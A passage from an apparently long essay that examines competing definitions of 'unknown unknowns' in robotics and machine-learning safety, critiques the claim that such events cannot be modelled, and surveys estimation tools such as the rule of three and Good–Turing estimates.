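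Researchers in machine learning disagree about black swans as well. Many assume that these events come from environments that change unpredictably. *A Black Swan Hypothesis* (2025) argues that rare, high-risk events can also occur in an unchanging environment, if people misjudge how likely or how harmful they are. Such an event has a fixed probability that someone could in principle measure, so it need not meet the distribution condition. Related terms such as "grey swan" and "dragon-king" have also appeared. Glette-Iversen and Aven found in *On the meaning of and relationship between dragon-kings, black swans* (2021) that the relations between these terms were still unclear despite considerable research.

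### Out-of-distribution inputs

Whether an input counts as out-of-distribution depends on how one measures its difference from the training data. *Can you trust your Agent?* (Haider, Roscher et al., 2024) lists several ways to do this for reinforcement learning systems. Under the strictest, anything that did not occur in training is unknown, which would include almost every step a robot takes.

Looser definitions rely on similarity. Engineers can measure the distance between the robot's current state and the nearest state in the training data, or they can train a second network to predict the next state from the current state and action, and treat a large prediction error as a sign of unfamiliar conditions. These two measures can disagree. A robot that stands still on ice has an ordinary height, tilt and speed, so the distance is small, but the prediction error jumps when it pushes off and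 its foot slides. Other definitions compare the meaning of inputs. The white dog may be close to the white cats in the training photographs in colour and outline, but it is a different animal.

None of these definitions requires the condition to be new to the engineers. The engineers may know it well, have plenty of data on it that they did not use for training, and even know when it will occur. For example, a robot trained only in daylight encounters out-of-distribution images every evening.

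An out-of-distribution input is not necessarily dangerous. Haider and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to lift a box and carry it to a target, which it did in 99 of 100 trials. They then tested it on five changes that were new to the arm, one at a time. They counted a trial as safety-critical if the object fell to the floor or dropped onto the table from more than 10 centimetres. When the box started near the edge of the table, only 12 of 100 trials were safety-critical. The number was 30 for a box twenty times as heavy, 36 for a sphere, 52 for a box twice as large in each dimension, and 68 for a box that moved.

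Some writers nevertheless treat the terms as equivalent. *Wild Patterns* calls cases that the training data do not statistically represent "unknown unknowns", and recommends novelty detection to find them. Haider and colleagues use "novel", "unknown" and "out-of-distribution" interchangeably. But a true unknown unknown can produce an ordinary input. If the new object looks like a shopping bag, the camera image will be close to many in the training data.

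### Confident errors

In machine learning, "unknown unknown" most often means a *confident error*, an input that a classifier mislabels with high confidence. Joshua Attenberg and colleagues used the phrase this way in a study of how people can catch a classifier's mistakes. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues later used a mislabelled white dog as an example.

A typical classifier gives each possible label a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. It chooses the label with the largest number, and that number is its confidence. An error is confident if the confidence exceeds some threshold, for example 0.95. Errors below the threshold are known unknowns, because the software can pass low-confidence inputs to a person.

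A confident error may meet almost none of the four conditions. A classifier is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy. Of 10,000 photographs that a calibrated classifier labels with 99 per cent confidence, about 100 will have the wrong label. Engineers can reliably predict this number without knowing which photographs are mislabelled.

The white dog is more troublesome because it makes the calibration inaccurate. Suppose the engineers measured the 1 per cent error rate on photographs without white dogs, and the robot then moves to a neighbourhood where 500 of its 10,000 high-confidence images show one. If the classifier calls every white dog a cat, it will make about 595 errors instead of the expected 100. Even so, anyone can photograph white dogs, and the engineers would have found the gap by looking through the training set. *Model Rectification via Unknown Unknowns Extraction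 from Deployment Samples* (Abrahao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes the deficiency caused by incomplete training data as a form of structural blindness.

Zhao, Zhang and Zhou (2021), in *Exploratory Machine Learning with Unknown Unknowns*, use the phrase for classes that are present in the training data but that people have mistaken for known ones. Suppose that a clinic trains a classifier on records of coughs and temperatures that doctors have labelled with one of two illnesses, but some of the patients actually have a third illness that only a scan would reveal. More such records will not help, because coughs and temperatures cannot separate the three illnesses. A longer 2020 version with the same title proposes that a model should pick out suspicious cases and that people should then collect new kinds of information, such as scans. A detector of out-of-distribution inputs would have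 little chance of finding the third illness, because the training data already contain many cases of it.

A new object does not necessarily cause a confident error, however, even though the classifier has no correct label for it. If the classifier calls the object a bag with 40 per cent confidence, the object is a known unknown in this usage, although nobody knows what it is. The usage does not apply to a network like the A1's walking policy, which outputs accelerations without labels or confidence.

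### Events that no software handles

*Analogue-digital systems with modes of physical behaviour* (Beggs and Tucker, 2014) defines the terms for people who write control software. A known unknown is an event that the designers knew might happen, in roughly the form it took, and wrote software to handle. An unknown unknown is an event that they did not expect and have no software to handle. In the paper's example of a race between driverless cars, a car that joins late is a known unknown if the designers allowed for adding cars.

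They also suggest how software might detect an unknown unknown as it happens. The designers divide the system's behaviour into *modes*. A racing car might have modes for driving on a clear track, driving near rivals, an imminent collision, leaving the track and faulty instruments. The software gives each mode a score between 0 and 1 for how well it fits the current situation. The designers set a threshold for an adequate score and record which modes can apply at the same time.

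Two results suggest that something unforeseen is happening. Either no mode reaches the threshold, as when the threshold is 0.3 and the best score is 0.2, or several modes reach it although the designers never allowed for them together. Beggs and Tucker imagine a military aircraft with a new contact on its radar, which could be a hostile plane or a civilian one. If "hostile" scores 0.6 and "civilian" 0.5, the software has two adequate descriptions that cannot both be true. Beggs and Tucker agree that an inquiry after a disaster could fairly fault the designers for not foreseeing this, but that such criticism would not be much help at the time.

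The worn actuator would produce neither result, because its readings fit normal walking. Beggs and Tucker give a similar example, in which a sensor measures a constant quantity and places it first between 0 and 5, then between 4 and 7. Together the readings suggest a value between 4 and 5, but the sensor may be drifting with wear. Under their definition, the worn actuator is a known unknown because the engineers expected wear and wrote a routine for it. The routine never starts, but the definition does not require it to.

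Under this definition, two kinds of event are also neither known unknowns nor unknown unknowns. The first is an event that the engineers expected but wrote no software for, such as the vandals. The second is an event that nobody expected but that the software covers, such as the new object if the robot has a general routine that stops it in front of any obstacle.

Dusparic and Cardozo (2021), in *Adaptation to Unknown Situations as the Holy Grail of Learning-Based Self-Adaptive Systems*, distinguish known unknowns from unknown unknowns slightly differently. They define a known unknown as something the system has not experienced but has some mechanism to deal with, such as learning or asking a person. An unknown unknown is something that neither the system nor its designers foresaw. These categories can overlap. For example, if nobody foresaw that a robot would encounter ice, but the robot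 can learn to deal with it while walking, ice fits both definitions.

### Ontological uncertainty

Safety engineers often distinguish three kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatory* uncertainty is randomness that remains no matter how much one learns about a process. *Epistemic* uncertainty is ignorance that more data could reduce. *Ontological* uncertainty arises when something relevant is missing from the model.

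Suppose, for example, that a rough floor shifts the robot's foot by a few millimetres at each step. The engineers think that the average shift is either 1 or 3 millimetres, with equal odds, and that single steps vary around the average with a standard deviation of 2 millimetres. The variance of the next shift is then 5. Variation between steps contributes 2², or 4, which is aleatory. Doubt about the average contributes the other 1, because each candidate lies 1 millimetre from their midpoint. This part is epistemic, and enough measurements will remove it. Neither part allows for ice, which the engineers left out of the model. If the robot steps on ice and its foot slides 80 millimetres, the slip is about 35 standard deviations from the expected shift, which makes it practically impossible under the model.

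Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, trace ontological uncertainty to environments that nobody can fully specify. Such environments contain previously unknown, or even unknowable, conditions, and they can shift over time to conditions that the designers did not consider. As a result, the specification of what the system should do is incomplete.

This notion is close to the novelty condition, but it describes a gap in a model or specification, not an event. The gap exists before anything happens, and it may never matter. It can also be deliberate, as in Madala and Do's example, where engineers left out snow.

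ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, comes closer to describing unknown unknowns as events. According to Haider and colleagues, it treats them as input conditions that nobody considered during design and that could lead to harmful behaviour. This adds the condition that harm must be possible, which is much weaker than Taleb's condition of extreme impact.

### Unawareness

In decision theory, people are *unaware* of a possibility if it is missing from their list of ways the world could be. This differs from giving it a probability of zero, which requires having thought of it.

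Unawareness is hard to model. In the standard approach, a list of *states* covers everything that could be the case, and a person knows whatever is true in all the states she considers possible. Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini proved in 1998 that this approach cannot represent unawareness, given some plausible assumptions. Under these assumptions, an engineer who is unaware of ice does not know whether there is ice, and does not know that she does not know. She is also unaware of her own unawareness, and she can never know that she is unaware of ice, because that would mean thinking of ice.

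These assumptions lead to a contradiction. Since the engineer is unaware of her unawareness of ice, she does not know that she is unaware of ice, and she does not know that she does not know this. But nobody can ever know that they are unaware of ice, so "she does not know that she is unaware of ice" is true in every state on the list. In the standard approach, people know whatever is true in every state, so the engineer does know that she does not know she is unaware of ice, which contradicts the earlier conclusion. Theorists who want to describe unawareness have to change the model, for example by giving people shorter lists than the theorist's own.

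Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013 that when a list of possibilities grows, the old ones should keep their probabilities relative to each other. Suppose engineers expect a robot's next breakdown to come from a wet floor with probability 0.6 and from a flat battery with probability 0.4. If they then discover that ice is another possible cause and give it 0.2, the wet floor falls to 0.48 and the battery to 0.32, still a ratio of 3 to 2. The rule does not determine how much probability to give to ice.

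Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson argued in 2021 that the rule does not hold in general, because a discovery can be evidence about the old possibilities. Ice, for instance, means that the robot has been working in the cold, which drains batteries, so the engineers have reason to raise the battery's share relative to the wet floor's. Some researchers have applied these ideas to reinforcement learning, with programs whose list of states can grow.

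Unawareness fits the novelty condition best of these notions, but it is relative to one person or team and has no separate condition about data. It therefore covers the motor fault in the supplier's log.

### Four cases, nine verdicts

The table applies each notion to the four cases.

| Notion | White dog | Worn actuator | New object | Vandals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four conditions | No | No | Yes | No, engineers thought of them |
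| Knight's uncertainty | No, errors can be counted | No, records exist | Yes, as the sixth factor | Yes |
| Taleb's black swan | No | No | Only if the impact is extreme | No |
| Aven's black swan | No | No | Only if the outcome is extreme | Yes, if the crash is severe enough |
| Out-of-distribution input | Depends on the measure | No, readings look normal | Usually | Yes, unless training included pushes |
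| Confident error | Yes | Does not apply | Only if the classifier is confident | Does not apply |
| Unexpected, with no software | Yes | No | Yes, unless a general routine covers it | No, but not a known unknown either |
| Ontological uncertainty | No, the model includes dogs | No | Yes | No, engineers considered them |
| Unawareness | Only of the gap in the photographs | No | Yes | No |

A researcher who looks for confident errors and a roboticist who applies the four conditions could both report on "unknown unknowns" with no cases in common. A familiar hazard, such as the worn actuator, can still go unnoticed while it is happening. The worn actuator is not an unknown unknown in any row, but it may be the most likely of the four to make the robot fall.

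Confusing these notions leads to practical mistakes, such as relying on an out-of-distribution detector for protection against unknown unknowns. Haider and colleagues tested three detectors on their robot arm, using changes they had chosen themselves. With the moving box, the best detector seemed nearly perfect by the usual measure. It rated a random moment with the moving box as less familiar than a random normal one 98 per cent of the time. But when judged on whether its alarm came early enough to prevent a dangerous drop by stopping the arm, it scored 29 per cent. It also raised false alarms in practically every trial that did not need an alarm.

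Another mistake is to use the rate of confident errors to estimate the danger from unforeseen events. A team that finds 3 confident errors in 10,000 test images learns about images like those, but nothing about objects absent from the test. Training several networks and checking whether they disagree does not solve this, because they may all lack a class for a new object and all label it a bag.

Confusing Knight's uncertainty with unknown unknowns can lead to two mistakes. If the engineers call the vandals an unknown unknown, they may not ask operators in other towns how often people attack robots. If they treat every unknown unknown as uncertainty in Knight's sense, they may give each hazard on their list a cautious range of probabilities and believe that they have covered everything.

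Calling a disaster a black swan can also serve as an excuse. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers reports a complaint of this kind from Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a professor of management science and engineering. People have applied the term to Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima meltdowns and the oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Paté-Cornell reserves it for events that nobody could imagine because nothing like them had happened before. She contrasts it with a "perfect storm", in which several forces combine to do more harm than the sum of their separate effects. If a robot falls because of a worn motor, a low battery and a wet floor, that is a perfect storm. The engineers had listed all three hazards and could have tested the robot under the combination.

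The choice of definition matters most when reducing unknown unknowns becomes a target. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* suggests treating general safety objectives as an optimisation problem of maximising the known knowns and minimising the unknown unknowns. If unknown unknowns are errors with a confidence above 95 per cent, a team can eliminate them by capping the reported confidence at 90 per cent, without correcting any labels. If they are unexpected events that no software handles, a routine that stops the robot whenever nothing else applies will remove most of them from the count. Such a routine may well make the robot safer, although stopping in the middle of a road can be dangerous. Under the four conditions, neither change would reduce the number, because the engineers would know no more about the robot's surroundings than before.

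## The argument that no model can be had

Cao and colleagues infer from the conditions on data, timing and distribution that unknown unknowns lead to the "unavailability of models for scientific discoveries and understanding". They do not spell out the steps in between, but the argument seems to run like this:

1. A usable model of an event is either fitted to observed cases or derived from known laws.
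2. People have observed almost no cases of an unknown unknown.
3. No known law gives its timing or its distribution.
4. So no model of the event is available.
5. So if a system's safety depends on having such a model, nobody can assure the system against the event.

The conclusion follows only if "model" means the same thing throughout. For a robot that may meet ice, a model could be a forecast of when the robot will meet it, a formula for how its body moves on ice, or a limit on how far ice can push it off course. The argument works much better against forecasts than against formulas or limits.

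### Where models come from

Most engineering models mix data and laws. In the A1's equation of motion, the tables A and B come from physics, but engineers have to measure how slippery a floor is. They can also build a model by combining familiar parts. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco stalled a whole fleet of driverless cars. No law of nature describes such an event, but even if nobody had ever recorded one, an analyst who knew how one car behaves at a dark traffic light and how many lights a failed substation would darken could have simulated the jam.

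However, somebody has to think of running that simulation, borrowing figures from a similar hazard, or asking experts for a guess. The premise should therefore include these other sources of models, but none of them helps with an event that nobody has listed.

### Data in other people's hands

The claim that almost no cases exist is false for some of the examples roboticists give, such as freezing rain. The engineers may have no records of their robot on ice, but physics lets them use other people's records to calculate limits on its motion without testing it there. A foot can push sideways against the ground with a force of at most μ times the force pressing it down, where μ, the coefficient of friction, depends on the two surfaces. On level ground, the robot therefore cannot speed up or brake at more than about μ × 9.81 metres per second squared. If μ is 0.6, a plausible value for rubber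 on a dry floor, a robot walking at 0.35 metres per second needs at least 1 centimetre to stop. If μ is 0.05, as it may be on wet ice, the robot needs at least 12 centimetres.

A defender of the argument could answer that friction coefficients do not show how a learned policy will react when the feet slide, but the engineers can test this by lowering the friction in their simulator. A better answer is that ice was never an unknown unknown by the standard of a competent team. This keeps the premise true by narrowing what counts as an unknown unknown. The premise holds for radioactivity before anyone recognised its traces, but not for freezing rain. In practice, a team cannot fairly say that there are no data until it has looked well beyond its own training set.

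### The probability of the wheel

The same objection has less force against the premise about laws. The law of gravity lets astronomers predict asteroid impacts decades ahead, but only for asteroids that somebody has found. The obstacle to predicting an event that nobody has thought of is logical. Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, quote the economists John Kay and Mervyn King on the invention of the wheel. Before the wheel was invented, nobody could discuss the probability of its invention, because describing the wheel well enough to do so would have meant inventing it.

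The economist Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty, and thought economists may treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event. Lehman and colleagues reply that a caveman, who has no concept of a computer, has no basis for estimating the year in which someone will invent graphics processors. Friedman's assumption may be good enough for describing how people bet, but an engineer needs a probability that someone can work out before the event and defend, and no one can do that for an event that isn't on the list of possibilities.

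Vaguer descriptions avoid this obstacle. A person who had never imagined a wheel could still have assigned a probability to "somebody will find a better way to move heavy stones". Statisticians can sometimes estimate how often new kinds of events will occur, but not what they will be.

An analyst also cannot easily correct for missing variables. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) describes an analysis that leaves out half of the key variables. In reality, the analyst would not know what proportion was missing. Even one who did could not just halve the confidence in every conclusion, because the variables interact and the missing half may account for much more or much less than half of the probability.

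### Newton's laws on ice

A model of an event is different from a model of the machine during the event. The first might give the probability that the robot's next step lands on ice, while the second gives the motion of the body once the feet have lost most of their grip. Newton's laws still apply on ice, so engineers who never thought of ice still have a correct theory of how forces move the robot. Cao and colleagues use this theory when the robot leaves its safety envelope. Their software recalculates the tables A and B from the robot's current state, and the backup controller works from the new tables without needing information about what caused the problem.

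However, the A1's model depends on an assumption about grip as well as on Newton's laws. The A1's actions are accelerations of the body, and Cao and colleagues built B on the assumption that the body accelerates as commanded. This is roughly right while the feet grip, but it fails on ice. If the controller commands the robot to brake at 2 metres per second squared on ice with a μ of 0.05, the feet can supply only 0.49 metres per second squared. By the next reading, a thirtieth of a second later, the robot is moving 0.05 metres per second faster than the model predicts, and all of that difference goes into the model mismatch f. Recalculating the tables does not help, because in the A1's equations A changes only with the angles of the body and B does not change at all, so neither contains any information about the ground.

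An event can also change the machine. If a leg breaks, the engineers' figures for the robot's reach and balance are wrong. If a sensor fails, the software calculates the robot's motion correctly but from the wrong state. Cao and colleagues explicitly assume that the computer, the mechanical parts and the sensors all work. Their machine model therefore covers surprises in the surroundings better than surprises inside the robot.

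### Bounds in place of distributions

The missing grip does no harm if its effect is small enough. This suggests a weaker kind of model, which gives only a limit on an effect and requires no distribution or list of causes. Engineers who make a controller work for every friction coefficient μ from 0.05 upwards have covered ice, spilled oil and wet leaves, whether or not they thought of them.

Cao and colleagues' guarantee for their backup controller depends on a bound of this kind. They assume that the mismatch, on a weighted measure, is at most a tenth as large as the robot's distance from the state that the controller is steering towards. As a rough illustration, if forward speed were the only part of the state that mattered, a robot moving 0.3 metres per second too fast could have a mismatch of up to 0.03 metres per second at each reading. Braking on ice in the example above produced a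 mismatch of 0.05, so the proof would not guarantee that the robot stays upright, though the robot still might.

*Research on Optimal Control Problem Based on Reinforcement Learning under Knightian Uncertainty* (2025) uses bounds similarly. It deals with random disturbances whose volatility, or typical size, is known only to lie between a lower and an upper limit. When the two limits are equal, the method becomes the ordinary one for a known volatility.

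In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a learning program that can consider a set of possible environments without giving them probabilities. It picks the action whose worst expected result across that set is best. Suppose one route gets a delivery robot home in 50 to 90 per cent of attempts, and another in 60 to 70 per cent. A program that compares the midpoints takes the first route, at 70 per cent against 65, while a worst-case program takes the second, because 60 is better than 50. Aryal and colleagues tested their program on simple choices in an environment with this kind of uncertainty. In the worst case, its results were closer to the best possible than those of conventional learners.

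As with the urn, someone still has to write down the set, and a flood that closes both routes is outside it. Bounds from physics are safer, since μ cannot be negative and a motor cannot exceed its maximum force. But a true bound can be too wide to be useful. No controller can make a robot walk when μ is zero. Engineers therefore choose a tighter limit, usually from experience, and an unforeseen event may exceed it.

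### What one occurrence can teach

Cao and colleagues push their conclusion too far by including "scientific discoveries and understanding". Discovery often begins with the first occurrence, and one case is sometimes enough to find a mechanism. Suppose that the robot's log contains ten readings in which the controller commanded braking at 2 metres per second squared and the body slowed at 0.49. Dividing 0.49 by 9.81 gives a μ of 0.05, so the robot was on ice or something equally slippery. The engineers can now explain the fall and calculate how the robot will slide on the next patch. They still cannot say how often it will meet one, because estimating a frequency takes many cases. One case is not always enough to find the mechanism either, because the crash may destroy the log or leave several explanations open.

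Learning algorithms tend to learn less from a single case than people do, because a replay buffer holds so few readings from a rare slip. Lehman and colleagues contrast the algorithms with a child who touches a hot stove once and never again, and they see the algorithms' weakness as one symptom of a wider problem.

### How reinforcement learning leaves surprises out

Lehman and colleagues argue that the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning excludes unknown unknowns from the start. They use "Knightian uncertainty" roughly as a synonym for unknown unknowns, although Knight's own term is broader. They define a system as robust to such uncertainty if it succeeds, or at least fails gracefully, in new situations that nobody could foresee.

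This mathematics, the *Markov decision process*, describes learning in terms of states, actions and rewards, as in the A1's training. It assumes that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Lehman and colleagues object to several assumptions that researchers usually make when they apply it.

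One is that the system will work in the same world it trained in, and that this world won't change. Training then gives a policy no reward for being able to cope with anything else. In January 2025 they thought it very ambitious to expect a car trained only on American roads to drive in Britain without further training, as human visitors do.

Another assumption concerns time. Researchers usually multiply each future reward by a discount factor γ, a number below 1, once for every step of delay:

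G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Cao and colleagues set γ to 0.9 for the A1, which runs at thirty time steps a second. A reward one second away counts for 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent, of an immediate one, and a reward two seconds away counts for less than 0.2 per cent. This is probably long enough for the robot to learn to balance, but the effects of its actions a minute later have practically no influence on what it learns.

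Researchers also divide experience into separate episodes, each with a fresh start. Lehman and colleagues give the example of a robot that finishes its task slightly faster by wearing out its motors. The wear is negligible within one episode but adds up over the robot's life. Many algorithms also train on shuffled data from different periods. They cannot distinguish early mistakes from recent ones, so they cannot learn how the robot overcame the early ones.

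Finally, the usual aim is the best average result. Two taxis that both arrive after 40 minutes on average are equally good by this standard, even if one varies by 5 minutes and the other by 20. Averages taken over one machine at a time also don't show what happens when many copies share a policy. Hundreds of driverless cars may all fail on the same day in the same rare weather, and something close to this happened during the San Francisco power cut.

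Researchers have relaxed all of these assumptions. Some train the learner against added noise, some vary the simulator, and some use *meta-learning*, in which the learner practises on many different tasks so that it can pick up new ones quickly. Lehman and colleagues reply that in each case a person has to decide in advance what will vary. For example, someone has to think of varying friction before a simulator can try different values of it. They call this approach "anticipate-and-train".

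They also do not trust neural networks to fill the gaps. They imagine a network that has learned to separate edible from deadly mushrooms by the size and thickness of the cap. The network may classify an unfamiliar species as edible, although a sensible forager would leave it alone. Detecting that an input is new does not settle how to respond either, because hesitating is right with an unfamiliar mushroom but may be fatal on a motorway.

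They add that optimisation can make matters worse. An airline that loads just enough fuel to reach the destination saves a little on every ordinary flight, but leaves the crew no time to find another airport if they cannot land as planned. The airline can know that spare fuel would help without modelling what might prevent the landing.

### Evolution's way of coping

For contrast, Lehman and colleagues turn to biological evolution, which involves no forecasts and no theory of risk. In the late 1980s, zebra mussels travelled from Europe to the Great Lakes in the ballast tanks of ships. They spread rapidly, displaced native species and clogged water pipes, although nothing had prepared them for North America in particular. Lehman and colleagues attribute this sort of robustness to four factors that work together:

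- Over long periods, lineages that cannot cope with change die out.
- Pressure to diversify keeps producing new ways of living, each of which amounts to a bet on the future.
- Each species' adaptations create new situations for other species, so the tests keep changing.
- Almost anything about an organism can change, including how it learns.

They call this "diversify-and-filter". Hamidi and Deacon (2025) largely agree in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, and point to a version that works within a single lifetime. The immune system recombines pieces of DNA semi-randomly, producing a large stock of different cells, and those that happen to recognise an invader multiply. The body can therefore respond to substances that neither it nor any of its ancestors ever met. Hamidi and Deacon recommend using optimisation to handle known unknowns and an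 open-ended search for novelty to handle unknown unknowns.

The comparison has serious weaknesses as a guide for engineers. Evolution's robustness is mostly that of life as a whole, and individual organisms and species die out along the way. Trilobites did well for over 200 million years and then went extinct. Lehman and colleagues can treat that extinction as part of evolution's filtering, but a hospital that owns one robot cannot treat the robot's failure that way. Invasive species are also a biased sample, because people notice the mussels that spread and not the creatures that died in the ballast tanks.

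More importantly, evolution does rely on data. Every living lineage has survived billions of years of surprises, and its genes are in a sense fitted to them, but the next shock may not resemble the earlier ones. Evolution therefore supports the claim that a population can survive surprises without forecasting them, if it can withstand heavy losses. Developers can accept such losses in a simulator. Lehman and colleagues suggest training many different policies under normal conditions and discarding those that fail on unusual test cases. But a person or a language model has to invent the test cases, so the method still requires some of the anticipation it was meant to avoid.

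### Learners whose list of states can grow

A Markov decision process with a large enough set of states can contain any event, including ice, floods and earthquakes, each with a small probability. These surprises are missing because researchers don't include them in the states and the training data. Lehman and colleagues come close to conceding this when they say that some extensions of reinforcement learning meet their criticism in theory but not in practice.

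Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, give a more direct reply. They use "unknown unknown" for a state that is missing from the learner's list, whether or not the engineers know about it. The learner starts with a partial list of states and an estimate of the reward to expect from each action in each state. When it reaches an unlisted state, it adds the state to the list, uses the average of its existing estimates as the initial estimate there, and then corrects the estimates through experience.

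Zhu and colleagues prove an upper limit on the learner's *regret*, the total reward it loses compared with the best possible policy. When the number of episodes T is large, this limit grows roughly in proportion to √T. With a hundred times as many episodes, the limit on total regret grows only about tenfold, so the limit on the average loss per episode falls to about a tenth. A learner that is unaware of some states at first can therefore still approach the best policy in the end.

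The proof depends on conditions that a robot outdoors would not meet. It assumes that the full set of states is finite and never changes, even though the learner does not know all of it, and that the learner returns to the same starting point after every episode, however badly the last one ended. It also assumes a "homeland condition", under which, with high probability, no unknown state is better than the average known one. The average is therefore an optimistic first guess for the value of an unknown state, which suits a method that explores by trying whatever might turn out well. It is a poor guess where safety matters, because an unknown state may be dangerous, such as the top of a staircase.

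Zhu and colleagues show that reinforcement learning can represent a learner that is unaware of something. But their learner has no information about a new state until it reaches that state, so their method can recover from surprises but does not model them.

Large language models are another possible counterexample. Lehman and colleagues accept that training on very broad data produces sensible behaviour in many situations that nobody planned for, and they describe the remaining failures as a moving target. The failures they list date from 2024 or earlier, and models have become far more capable since, so this part of their case is already dated. The logical point about the wheel still holds, because a very capable model might work out what to do within a second of meeting an unfamiliar situation without having been able to give the probability of that situation beforehand.

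### Training on the past in radio networks

*Resilient Radio Access Networks* (Matthiesen, Dekorsy and Popovski, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about radio access networks, the part of a mobile phone system that connects phones to the operator's core network by radio. Such a network is resilient if it keeps working through a disruption, perhaps less well than usual, and then recovers, even if nobody anticipated that kind of disruption. The paper recommends making few assumptions about the network's surroundings, keeping them general, and ensuring that the network still functions when they turn out to be false. It calls this approach "antipodal" to training a system on historical or synthetic data.

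Matthiesen and colleagues' main mathematical result explains part of the conflict. Most machine learning chooses the settings that minimise an average loss. They split this average into a part from normal operation and a part from a disruptive event with probability ε, and prove that the second part shrinks to zero as ε does. Suppose that normal operation has an average loss of 1, a disaster has a loss of 1,000, and ε is one in ten million. The disaster then adds 0.0001 to the average. Improving normal operation by a tenth of one per cent therefore lowers the average ten times as much as complete protection against the disaster.

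The engineers could raise the loss for a disaster to ten million, which would make it count as much as everything else together. But they need a rough estimate of ε to choose that figure, and Matthiesen and colleagues think that nobody can calculate ε for such events. The algorithm also needs examples. With a million independent training samples and the same ε, there is about a 90 per cent chance that none of them contains the disaster. Matthiesen and colleagues consider it futile to fill the gap with synthetic data. They are right if the aim is to generate every possible event, but too pessimistic if the aim is to reproduce the effects of those events. For example, a simulator that varies friction widely produces slippery ground even if nobody thought of ice.

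Their proof is about rare events, not unknown ones, so it applies equally to a disaster that everybody expects once in a thousand years. To connect the two, they argue that people can essentially anticipate any event that is not rare. Radioactivity is a counterexample, because uranium gave off radiation constantly, yet nobody anticipated this before 1896.

If past data cannot prepare the network, it has to learn during the disruption. Matthiesen and colleagues see this as the only option left within statistical machine learning, but an uncomfortable one, because the network must experiment to find out what works in the changed conditions, and an experiment might cut off a rescue team during a disaster. They suggest *causal learning*, which looks for relationships that stay the same when the surroundings change. A robot that has learned how forces move its body could keep that knowledge on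 ice and relearn only how well its feet grip. This would shorten the dangerous period of trial and error. Engineers do something similar when they keep Newton's laws and measure a new coefficient of friction.

Matthiesen and colleagues concede that language models may cope with many disruptions, and that statistical learning theory does not adequately explain how well they handle unfamiliar inputs. "Antipodal" is too strong a word, because although training on past data gives little incentive to prepare for rare events, engineers can still add other protections to the same system.

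### The version that survives

If nobody has thought of a kind of event, nobody has a model that gives the timing or probability of its first occurrence. In this form the conclusion is sound, but it is close to a definition because it follows from the novelty condition alone. The lack of data, which Cao and colleagues mention first, adds little to the argument.

Even so, it rules out a common way of arguing for safety. Suppose a team lists forty hazards, estimates a probability for each, and gets a total of one serious accident per million hours. If the individual figures are right and the hazards do not overlap, the real rate is at least that high. It may be much higher, and the team cannot find out by how much by refining the forty figures.

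The lack of a model rules out assurance only for systems whose safety depends on forecasting the event. Engineers can prove without any forecast that a robot will stay within its safety set as long as the sensors work and the mismatch stays below a certain size, but they cannot prove that the next surprise will stay below that size. They can use physics to justify some bounds, such as the greatest force a motor can exert. For others, such as how slippery the ground may get, they have to rely on past cases.

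## What can be estimated about kinds of event never yet seen

It may be possible to estimate the combined probability of events that are missing from every list, even though nobody can work out the probability of any one of them. A company cannot say which new kind of trouble its delivery robots will meet next month, but it may be able to tell from its records how often new kinds turn up. Three simple results make such estimates possible, as long as conditions stay the same.

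### A million clean kilometres

Suppose a fleet of robots has driven a million kilometres without a serious accident. The true accident rate could still be above zero. If each kilometre independently carries a small probability p of an accident, the chance of driving n kilometres without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn). At a true rate of one accident per million kilometres, the chance of a record like the fleet's is e⁻¹, or 37 per cent, so it would not be surprising. At three per million the chance is e⁻³, or about 5 per cent, and at higher rates it is lower. Statisticians therefore use 3/n as a 95 per cent upper limit on the rate, a method known as the *rule of three*.

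The rule's limit covers unknown causes as well as known ones, because every accident counts, whether it comes from ice, a broken motor or something nobody has imagined. But the limit applies only to how often accidents happen. It can't be used to predict what will cause the first one, when it will happen or how bad it will be. To show a rate below one accident per hundred million kilometres, the fleet must drive 300 million kilometres without an accident, and a single accident raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7.

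The rule assumes independence, which is easy to overlook. Suppose that 1,000 cars each drive 100 kilometres a day for 300 days, a total of 30 million kilometres, without an accident. The upper limit is then one accident per 10 million kilometres. But for an event that hits every car at once, such as the San Francisco power cut, the fleet has only 300 days of experience, so the limit is one such event every 100 days. Yoshida, in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, reports a similar warning from Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, that if all the traffic lights go out and 98 per cent of 1,000 cars cope, 20 cars are still in trouble at the same time.

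### Surprises that happened only once

A log of surprises contains more information than a clean record. Suppose a company has logged 500 moments when a robot did something unexpected and sorted them by cause. Some causes occur dozens of times, while 60 occur exactly once. The company wants to know the chance that the next surprise will have a cause not in the log.

*How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) points out that the obvious estimate of a cause's probability, its share of the log entries, is zero for any cause not yet observed.

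A better method is to take one surprise out of the log and check whether its cause appears among the other 499. If it does not, that surprise would have had a new cause if it had come last. Repeating this for all 500 gives 60 new causes, one for each *singleton*, a cause that occurs only once in the log. The estimated chance that the next surprise has a new cause is therefore 60/500, or 12 per cent. This is the *Good–Turing estimate*. Alan Turing had the idea while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, and his assistant I. J. Good published it in 1953. It estimates the *missing mass*, the total probability of all kinds not yet seen.

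If the 500 surprises came from a million kilometres of driving, the robots should meet a new kind about once every 17,000 kilometres. The next 50 surprises should include about six new kinds. For longer forecasts, statisticians use an extension called the Good–Toulmin estimate. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) describes it as extrapolating the number of discoveries to expect from further sampling.

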